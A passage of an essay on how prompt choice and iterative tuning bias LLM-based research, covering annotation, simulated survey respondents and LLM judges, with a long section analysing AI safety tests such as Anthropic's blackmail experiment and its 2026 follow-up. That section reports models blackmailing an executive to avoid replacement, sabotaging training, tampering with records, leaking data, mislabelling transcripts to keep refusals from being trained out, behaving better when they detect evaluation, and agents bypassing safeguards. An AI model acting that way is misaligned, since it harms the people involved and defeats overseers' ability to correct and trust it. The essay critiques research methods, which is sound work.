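Suppose a researcher tests ten hypotheses with each of five prompts. Prompt 1 gives the wrong answer for hypotheses 1 and 2, prompt 2 for hypotheses 3 and 4, and so on. Every prompt then has the same 20% risk of error, so knowing which prompt the researcher used doesn't help predict whether a conclusion is wrong, and prompt choice explains none of the variance in errors. Yet for every hypothesis, one of the prompts gives the wrong answer, so the feasibility of a wrong conclusion is 100%.

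The regression behind the 1% figure also measured prompts very coarsely. It recorded only whether a prompt included worked examples, which accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether its instructions were short or detailed, which accounted for 0.01%. It treated two paraphrases with the same level of detail as identical. The regression also controlled for the F1 score, so if a better prompt reduced errors by making the labels more accurate, the regression attributed that reduction to the F1 score. The best and worst prompts for a given model differed in F1 score by more than ten percentage points on average.

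The predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance. The most important by far was whether the regression found a significant difference, followed by the task. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% of the explained variance, yet dropping the weaker models cut the feasibility of reversing a finding from 68% to 20%. The low figure for prompts therefore supports the narrow claim that adding examples or detail will not by itself protect a study from wrong conclusions, but it does not show that a researcher can safely choose among prompts after seeing the results.

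### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents have even more choices to make. They decide which facts about each person to include in the prompt, how to phrase them, and whether to ask all the questions at once. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices affect these "silicon samples".

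The first study simulated 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, and the other measured gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins varied four things:

- the model (nine options)
- the temperature or, for reasoning models, the reasoning effort
- the personal details supplied (none, age and gender, or an extensive profile)
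- the presentation of the questions (all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time)

This gave 252 configurations. Cummins compared the answers from each configuration with the human data on three benchmarks: the ranking of participants, the distribution of scores, and the correlation between the two questionnaires.

No configuration did well on all three benchmarks. None ranked people well, since the highest correlation with the real participants' scores was .40 for just-world beliefs and .22 for gut feelings. Success on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of success on another. Configurations that ranked people better on just-world beliefs tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires.

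That correlation was .26 among the real participants. Across the configurations, it ranged from −.40 to .78, so a researcher could have reported a strong relationship in either direction or none. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with extensive profiles and one question at a time, gave .24. Changing only the temperature gave −.18 at 1.5, .00 at 0.5 and .17 at 0.

Some of the results are more favourable to silicon samples. The average correlation over all configurations was .21, close to the human value. Cummins also repeatedly split the 85 people into random halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was .24, compared with .26 for the simulations, so a typical configuration predicted the correlation nearly as well as a second sample of about 42 people. But correlations in such small samples are very noisy, so this is an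 easy standard to meet. The configuration that most often predicted better than the human half had received no personal details, so its success cannot come from simulating particular people.

Cummins's second study revisited a well-known result from Argyle and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-3 fill in one missing answer at a time for respondents to a 2016 US election survey, given their other answers. The strengths of the relationships between questions in the simulated data correlated at .72 with those in the real data. Cummins repeated the exercise for 500 respondents with 66 configurations, which differed in model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt style and the amount of information supplied.

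Only 53 configurations gave enough usable answers for the full analysis, partly because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. Across these, the correlation ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the method works much better or much worse than Argyle and colleagues found. The .84 may be unreliable, since it came from a configuration that gave complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents. Among configurations with complete answers for at least 100 respondents, the range was still .23 to .78. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable and the range was .01 to .86.

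GPT-3.5 Turbo with a full profile and a temperature of 1.5 performed best in the second study, but in the first study the same configuration did worse than about three quarters of the others at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires. A researcher therefore cannot justify a configuration just by citing a paper in which it worked.

Most of these comparisons varied more than the wording of the prompt. In the first study, the way Cummins divided the questions among prompts had a significant average effect on only one of five performance measures, while the amount of personal detail affected four. The wide ranges come from combining several choices, so they do not show how much a researcher could change the result by rephrasing alone.

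### Judge prompts and model rankings

Studies that use an LLM judge to compare other models often conclude with a ranking, and the choice of judge can change that ranking even if the prompt stays the same. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges the same prompt and 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with one based on the users' votes. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Researchers therefore have to keep the judge the same when they measure how a new prompt changes a ranking.

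They also have to measure how much the judge's verdicts vary between identical runs, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. Yorke did both in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). GPT-4.1, set to temperature zero, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Yorke changed the judge's instructions in three ways and ran every version at least twice. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini.

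| Change to the instructions | Questions with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | – | about 1 point |
| Add a description of the task as coding help | 23.3% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Ask for the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |

The excess is the share of changed outcomes minus the average share that changed when Yorke reran the two versions without edits. Most of the verdicts that changed with the first two edits might also have changed in a simple rerun. The overall score hardly moved, because changes in favour of one model roughly cancelled changes in favour of the other.

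Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties. GPT-4.1 mini came out ahead in all four versions that allowed reasoning, with average scores of about 53 to 54, while o3-mini came out narrowly ahead in all four that didn't, with scores of 49.4 to 49.9. This edit also removed instructions to write a reference answer and look for mistakes, so it changed more than the wording.

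Yorke also placed GPT-4.1 mini on a leaderboard with 27 other models. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in three runs with identical instructions. A developer who had rewritten the judge's prompt between the first two runs could easily have attributed the four-place rise to the new wording.

Closer paraphrases can also change verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) paraphrased published judge prompts four ways each, and human reviewers checked that the meaning stayed the same. For example, "Is the response understandable?" was reworded to use the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, a form of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt. Across the original and its four paraphrases, average agreement was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from its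 source, 0.47 for factual correctness and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue.

In some settings, the paraphrases reversed the ranking of two models. Subasic and colleagues found such reversals in the more objective tasks, so higher agreement there did not guarantee a stable ranking. No wording was consistently best, which makes it hard to justify choosing one in advance.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two judges, running each prompt 20 times per question and judge. Switching prompts changed the answer that the judge preferred in most runs for 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Repeating each prompt makes chance a less likely explanation for any single reversal, but ten questions are too few to estimate how common reversals are.

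### Results that show little effect, and newer models

The strongest evidence that prompt choice matters little comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). They tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with short, medium and long prompts. In one task, the judges were given the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and decided whether a model's answers were right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. Changing the prompt's level of detail altered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and changed 2.5% of the verdicts, compared with 1.2 points and 4.1% for changing the model.

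The accuracy figure is somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed. The prompt also affected which mistakes the judges made. With the short prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52% with the long one. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers. With the short prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject four right ones, overstating the tested model's score by about two percentage points. With the long prompt, the two kinds of error would almost cancel out. A two-point error doesn't matter for many purposes, but it can change the ranking of closely matched models.

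In a second task, the same ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the models by agreement with human ratings. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale, but ninth in two others. Some of these changes came from the rating scale rather than the wording. Ranks can also change easily when models perform almost equally well, and for sentiment all the models were close to the human ratings.

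*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) also reports that changing the prompt has a minimal effect. It describes a system that predicts how reliable each judge will be on a given item and then assembles a panel of judges. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a slightly different prompt, the system mostly selected the same panel members, and half of the predicted reliability scores changed by less than 0.1. But the other half changed by at least that much, so the paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence.

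Stronger models seem less sensitive to wording in several of these studies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in seven languages, switching among three prompts changed the average F1 scores of the two strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by less than one percentage point. But for a single judge and language, the best and worst prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, depending on the criterion. Averaged over all judges, the prompt also had a larger effect in Urdu (4.2 points) than in English (1.0 to 1.5 points). Baumann and colleagues likewise found that accuracy varied less between prompts for larger models.

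Other evidence is less encouraging or less clear. Cummins found no advantage for newer models in simulating people, although the newest model in the second study was GPT-5 mini. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 and concluded that GPT-5.1 had the same problem. But their figures for this comparison measure agreement between the two models, which ranged from 0.82 on objective tasks down to 0.25 on summaries. Two models can disagree about summaries even if neither changes its verdict when a researcher rewords the prompt.

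The effect of prompt choice may depend more on the type of item than on the age of the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff singled out 47 answers on which fewer than 90% of their judge designs agreed. Varying only the level of detail in the prompt changed 17.5% of the verdicts on these answers, seven times the rate for the full set, even though all ten judges were recent reasoning models.

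## Scenarios tuned to produce misbehaviour in AI safety tests

Most researchers who tune a prompt toward a result do so unintentionally, but some AI safety researchers deliberately rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves, and then report the misbehaviour. This can be sound research, depending on what they conclude from it.

### Why researchers search for failures

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Researchers therefore look for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail, a practice known as red-teaming.

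Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a model misbehaves in scenario *s*, and let *w*(*s*) be that scenario's share of real use. The rate of misbehaviour in real use is then the sum of *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s*) over all scenarios. Red-teaming looks for a single scenario *s*\* with a high *p*(*s*\*). Finding one refutes the claim that the model never misbehaves in this way, but it reveals very little about the rate in real use, since *w*(*s*\*) may be close to zero and the search doesn't measure *p*(*s*) anywhere else. Baumann and colleagues' distinction between feasibility and risk is much the same.

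Earlier failed prompts don't weaken a claim that a model can misbehave in at least one scenario, provided the misbehaviour recurs when someone reruns the successful scenario. The same is true of claims about what a model can do.

Tuning a scenario on one model can bias comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each misbehave in 20 of 1,000 possible scenarios, and only five of those scenarios are the same. A researcher tries scenarios on A until it misbehaves, then runs that scenario on both models. A is certain to misbehave, while B has a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of doing so. A looks four times as dangerous, although both models misbehave in 2% of scenarios, and starting with B would have reversed the result. The 25% does show that the two models tend to fail in the same scenarios, because if their failures were unrelated, a scenario found on A would work on B only about 2% of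 the time.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email. The system prompt gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning this goal and that an executive who planned to replace Alex the same day was having an affair. No prompt told the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers wrote the emails to suggest that legitimate objections would fail. They wanted any misbehaviour to take one form they could count and compare.

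Each model went through the scenario 100 times, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the responses, aided by some fixed text searches. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and 12 of the 16 models did so in more than half. In control prompts without the threat or the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In a parallel scenario about leaking confidential documents, the only misbehaviour under control conditions was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs.

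Anthropic disclosed that its researchers developed the scenarios on two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, "iteratively updating the prompts" to make harmful behaviour more likely. They did not search for scenarios in which only other companies' models fail.

New runs of the same prompt on the same model would probably give a rate close to 96%, since 96 cases in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 98%. The rate is therefore not necessarily inflated by luck, as in the winner's curse. However, the interval covers only repetitions of this prompt. The rate is high because the search found an unusual scenario, and more runs of that scenario cannot show how the model behaves in others.

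The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, leaves out much of this and gives the highest of 16 rates. The full title mentions a threat to the model, but a reader could easily take 96% as the rate for any threatened model. That rate comes from a scenario that researchers had tuned on one of the two models that reached it.

Critics have also overstated their case. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the researchers had to iterate on the prompt "over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. Anthropic confirmed the iteration in its post but gave no count. The company also said that it knew of no such cases in real use and that the research did not suggest models blackmail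 people spontaneously.

### Comparing models on a scenario tuned against two of them

The researchers tuned the scenario only on Claude models, so the high rates for other models are in one respect more impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% rate cannot be the result of fitting the prompts to Gemini. Anthropic had not necessarily expected the scenario to work so well on other models. Its success there suggests a weakness that many models shared in 2025.

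The rates do not necessarily rank the models. The table shows how seven of them behaved in three versions of the experiment, as percentages of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Document leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (used for tuning) | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (used for tuning) | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
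| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

Which model looks worst depends on which column a reader sees. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta tie in the first version. Without the goal conflict, Grok still blackmails in half of the runs and GPT-4.1 never does, but in the document scenario GPT-4.1 has a much higher rate than Grok. Claude Opus 4 falls from joint first to ninth among the 16 models, and Qwen3-235B rises from fifteenth to seventh.

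Llama 4 Maverick's original blackmail rate of 0% is even less secure. After what Anthropic calls a small addition to the prompt, the model blackmailed in 12% of runs. The 95% interval for 0 cases in 100 runs ends at about 4%, so the new rate is well above what the original result suggested. It is also higher than the rates of Claude Haiku 3.5 (10%) and Qwen3-235B (9%), but those two models received only the original prompt. The researchers were right to report the 12% separately, because the main comparison would otherwise have included an extra round of tuning for Llama alone. The result shows that Llama can also blackmail, but we don't know how high the rate would have gone for any of the three models with more tuning.

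Another short addition had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 in the system prompt that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment, and that it should first consider which. In 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation. Including the runs where it took no position, these figures imply an overall rate of between 16% and 30%, compared with at least 86% without the addition.

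Anthropic suggests that contrived tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in realistic settings. That is possible, but the model, not the experimenters, sorted the runs into "real" and "evaluation", and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also notes that the tests might overestimate misbehaviour, because the prompt put all the important facts close together and a model may be inclined to use every fact it is given.

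The AI's name in the prompt can affect how a model behaves. In the blackmail experiment, every model was called Alex. In a later test of research sabotage, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

### The 2026 follow-up

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described new failures in models from six developers. They again searched deliberately for scenarios that would produce failures, but were much more cautious about the rates. For three behaviours, they ran a fixed scenario 20 times per model, with an AI auditor playing the human characters, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts. They also named the models they had mainly used to develop each scenario.

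| Behaviour | Main models used for tuning | Highest count in 20 runs | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a training run | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 | 0 |
| Tampering with company records | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V4, 20 | 2 |
| Leaking confidential information | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 | 0 |

Lynch and colleagues state that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are "not enough to rank models by rate". A count of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and a count of 3 in 20 with a rate between 5 and 36%. More runs would narrow these intervals but would not remove the effect of searching for scenarios that produce misbehaviour. A model may have a low rate only because the researchers did not find the version of the scenario that works on it. Lynch and colleagues therefore call their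 rates across models "biased by adverse selection" and propose fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer.

In the leaking scenario, Opus 4.5's rate of zero is partly a result of the researchers' revisions to the scenario. The same model leaked information more often in earlier versions, where a human character played a more active part. The main case study for this scenario also comes from Opus 4.5, which coached an employee to disclose information. The researchers give no rate for such coaching because they could not reliably classify it automatically.

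Tuning does not explain every difference between models, however. The researchers developed the record-tampering scenario largely on Opus 4.5, so any effect of tuning should have raised that model's count. But Opus 4.5 tampered with records in two runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. This is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek V4 was more likely to tamper with records in this scenario, though not that it behaves worse in general.

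A fourth experiment in the same report supports a firmer conclusion because it compares each model with itself. LLM judges labelled 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, the error rate was 3.3%.

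Both conditions used the same transcripts and the same definition of compliance, so the choice of transcripts cannot have created the difference, although it may have made it larger. That choice matters far more for comparisons between developers. The researchers had picked refusals over AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important, and did not look equally hard for topics that might sway other models. They therefore warn against treating the other models' lower error rates as proof that those models are more reliable judges.

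Even here, the token limit changed the result. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, some of Opus 4.8's calls ended before it reached a label, and its measured error rate was 50.0%. Raising the limit to 32,000, a fix that did not depend on the answers, produced the 74.4% rate.

### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the case for existence proofs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of this kind of research. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of lessons with Nim, a chimpanzee for whom he had high hopes, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Prompt iteration carries the same danger, though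 the blackmail researchers knew they were steering the model and reported it.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming literature, and they do not apply equally to *Agentic Misalignment*.

Many claims rest on anecdotes. The main example is a widely repeated story that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using the site, and the prompts and transcript are not public. *Agentic Misalignment* does much better, with 100 runs per model and published code, so others can check that the behaviour recurs.

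**Studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions.** The blackmail experiment largely avoids this problem because its control prompts show that the models misbehaved because of the threat or the goal conflict. The other pressures in the scenario may have been necessary too. For studies of conflicting goals, Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavers there too, its wavering in the original scenario may have little to do with self-preservation.

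**What counts as scheming is often unclear.** A model that has a strong goal and only one way to reach it may just be following instructions. In the blackmail experiment, most models still misbehaved at least occasionally without an assigned goal, which weakens this explanation. Claude Opus 4 also still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96%, when it was directly told not to use personal affairs as leverage. Neither result settles whether the model was pursuing its own goal or playing a role suggested by the scenario.

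**Researchers interpret their findings too strongly.** Summerfield and colleagues object to phrases such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", and compare a model to an actor, whose conduct on stage predicts little about their conduct elsewhere. Disclosure and control prompts cannot answer this objection. However, deception is hard to describe without attributing some belief or aim to the deceiver, and a model's behaviour in a role matters if companies deploy it in that role.

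Summerfield and colleagues also object that the blackmail scenario itself shows models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals "relatively little about their propensity to do so". They are right, and Anthropic largely agrees. They are less fair when they write that the researchers "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other options, because the main post explains this in its methods section and repeats it among the limitations.

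Defenders of contrived tests reply that the blackmail experiment only needed to show that a model can behave this way. Developers train models not to blackmail people under any circumstances, including strange ones, so one reliable counterexample reveals a flaw in the training. The flaw matters even if the model treated the scenario as fiction, because a deployed model cannot always tell fiction from reality, and someone could deliberately feed it emails that resemble the test.

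Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can highlight worst cases but want to know how often such behaviour recurs. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out could be cheating or making an honest mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show which. Repeating a scenario 100 times addresses random error but not the concern that the scenario itself provoked the behaviour. To address that, researchers would have to vary the scenario systematically and report the rate of misbehaviour in each version, including those where none occurred.

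Although the scenario was contrived, the experiment led the developers to a real gap in the model's safety training. In tracing the cause of the misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and had not prepared the model to act through tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters behave in fiction, which supports the critics' suspicion of role-play.

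Other kinds of evidence are needed to show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, such as coding agents that got around safeguards and deleted files. These cases did not depend on a researcher's scenario, so they can support claims about real use, unlike the blackmail experiment. However, dividing 698 by 183,000 would not give a rate, because the researchers found the posts with search terms for scheming, and users are more likely to share an alarming transcript than a dull one.

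### What a later rate of zero shows

Newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in the original scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* explains why such a result can mean very different things.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios similar in structure to their tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they used better responses, which included ethical reasons for the model's behaviour.

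But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better, although these looked quite unlike the tests. About 3 million tokens of this material matched the improvement that had taken some 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the wider assessment.

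The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without training on such scenarios. In situations unlike its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score even though only one has learned something that carries over to other situations.

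A model may also behave well because it detects the test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7%. Models trained after the study was published in June 2025 may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenario. Sonnet 4 could not have been, because its initial training came before publication.

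Once nearly every model scores zero, the scenario is also of little use for testing new safeguards. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried to test whether structuring a model's reasoning in a particular way reduces harmful actions in the blackmail and document scenarios. The researchers had committed in advance to reporting the effect as unmeasurable, rather than concluding that their method had failed, if no model misbehaved under ordinary prompting. The models clearly refused in the document scenario, and the unclear cases in the blackmail scenario looked like refusals cut off by the length limit. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

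A zero on the original test thus shows that a model no longer fails in that scenario and close variants of it. The score is stronger evidence when the developer kept similar scenarios out of training, as with Opus 4.5, but even then the test was not entirely independent. Kutasov and colleagues chose the methods they later applied to Opus 4.5 partly by comparing how models trained on many versions of their data did on these tests. They write that Opus 4.5's score reflects performance on their current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations.

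## Keeping prompt development apart from the final measurement

The blackmail scenario stopped being a fully independent test of Claude once Kutasov and colleagues used it to choose their training methods. Labelled items lose their independence in the same way when a researcher uses them to write or choose a prompt. The standard remedy is to develop the prompt on some labelled items and measure its accuracy on others.

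### Explore, Select, Evaluate

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled texts into three parts:

- **Explore (10–20%):** The researcher reads the model's errors, rewrites the prompt as often as they like, and ends up with a few promising candidates.
- **Select (40–60%):** The researcher runs every candidate on the same texts and keeps the one that agrees best with the human labels. From this point on, they may not edit any prompt.
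- **Evaluate (20–30%):** The researcher runs the chosen prompt, with all settings fixed, on texts that played no part in writing or choosing it. The paper reports this score.

Suppose the newspaper researcher has 500 labelled comments, half from each newspaper, and uses 100 for Explore, 250 for Select and 150 for Evaluate. A dozen rewrites on the Explore comments produce five candidates. If all five have a true accuracy of 85%, the winner's curse makes the best score on the Select comments about two to three points too high. The score on the Evaluate comments has no such bias, but it is less precise. Its standard error is

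√(0.85 × 0.15/150) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79 to 91%. With all 500 comments, the standard error would be only 1.6 points, but the score would then include comments that shaped the prompt.

Select gets the largest share because good prompts are hard to tell apart. Suppose one prompt is truly 3 percentage points more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of comments. A researcher would then pick the better prompt about 89% of the time with 250 comments and 78% with 100.

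The Evaluate set is too small to compare accuracy between newspapers reliably. With 75 comments from each, the difference in accuracy between the Courier and the Herald has a standard error of almost 6 points, so a 10-point gap could easily go unnoticed. A researcher who needs to compare groups should plan an Evaluate set large enough for that comparison.

In ordinary machine learning, researchers with little data often use nested cross-validation, which rotates the items so that each one serves for both development and testing. Fang and colleagues think this offers little benefit for prompts. Cross-validation usually trains a new model in each rotation, but here the language model stays the same, so a prompt gets the same labels every time, apart from random variation. Someone writing prompts by hand also cannot forget the errors they read in the previous rotation.

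### How the separation breaks down

Suppose the chosen prompt scores 81% on the Evaluate comments and the researcher hoped for 85%. They read the errors, find a gap in the rubric and fix it, and the score rises to 85%. The new prompt may be better, but the Evaluate comments have become Explore comments because the researcher used them to revise the prompt. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after each score on a hidden test set and their scores keep rising without any improvement in the models' true performance.

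Edits that don't improve accuracy can also reach the target. If every version of the prompt has a true accuracy of 82%, each has about a 17% chance of scoring at least 85% on 150 comments. With five versions, the chance that at least one does so would be about 60% if their errors were independent. In practice it is somewhat lower, because all five are tested on the same comments. The researcher can honestly report the original 81%, or label new comments and test the revised prompt on those.

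Similar items in different parts of the data are harder to notice. Readers who reply to the same column often make the same joke, and a random split will put some versions of it in Explore and others in Evaluate. Suppose 30 of the 150 Evaluate comments repeat jokes that the researcher has already dealt with. If the prompt gets 95% of these right and 80% of the rest, it scores 83%, although its accuracy on comments about new columns would be 80%. Baumann and colleagues removed duplicates from their data sets, but that may not catch the same joke in different words. Assigning all comments on the same column to the same part is safer.

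Grouped comments also provide less information than the same number of independent comments. If the 150 Evaluate comments come from 30 columns with five comments each, and errors within a column have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 3.9 points.

With a public benchmark, earlier work may already have used the test items to develop the prompt. If a researcher reuses the best-scoring prompt from an earlier paper, that prompt may have scored best partly by chance on those items, and a new random split cannot correct for this if the earlier paper used all of them. The model may also have seen the answers in training, which is why Fang and colleagues advise against publishing data and labels before the annotation is complete. Newly collected texts avoid both problems.

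### Too few labels to divide

With only 50 labelled comments, Evaluate would get about 15, giving a standard error of 9 points. A researcher might then use all 50 to choose the prompt and present the result as if the choice had needed no labels. Early work on few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a handful of examples, made a similar mistake.

Few-shot learning was appealing because it needed very little labelled data, but Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose their prompts than they showed the model. GPT-3's developers, for instance, had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve its accuracy on validation data.

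Perez and colleagues tested prompt selection without this extra data. They used 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompts for each type. For nine models, from one with 82 million parameters to the largest GPT-3, they chose a prompt using only five labelled examples. In one method, the model predicted each example from the other four, and in another it predicted each from those before it. They averaged the results over all 120 orders of the examples.

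The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, the first method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. It was about 13% worse than average in roughly a quarter of cases.

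The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat overstated. Perez and colleagues estimated accuracy on 120 test examples and seem to have used the same estimates both to pick the best prompt and to score it. If so, the winner's curse also inflates the best prompt's score. The models are also old, and few annotation projects have just five labels. But the argument about what counts as labelled data still holds. Perez and colleagues wanted researchers to compare such methods with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels. By that standard, the newspaper researcher, who used 350 labels to write and choose the final prompt, cannot claim that the model needed no labelled data just because that prompt contains no examples.

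### What it costs to reuse held-out items

Standard corrections for multiple tests work for prompts fixed in advance, but they fail when the score of one prompt influences the wording of the next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, and used half for training and half as held-out data. They kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a minimum size. Then they combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half into one classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, because the labels were random, but it scored over 63% on both halves.

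The held-out half had served only to confirm individual variables. By chance, each confirmed variable had a correlation of about 0.015 with the label in that half, which is far too small to matter alone, but 500 of them together are enough to produce an accuracy of 63%. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the problem.

A person who edits a prompt does not check 10,000 variables, so a few looks at a large held-out set do much less damage. To allow more looks, Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the researcher and the held-out items:

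1. The researcher submits a question, such as the accuracy of a new prompt.
2. The algorithm compares the answer on the development items with the answer on the held-out items.
3. If the two are close, it returns the answer from the development items. The researcher learns only that the held-out answer is similar.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

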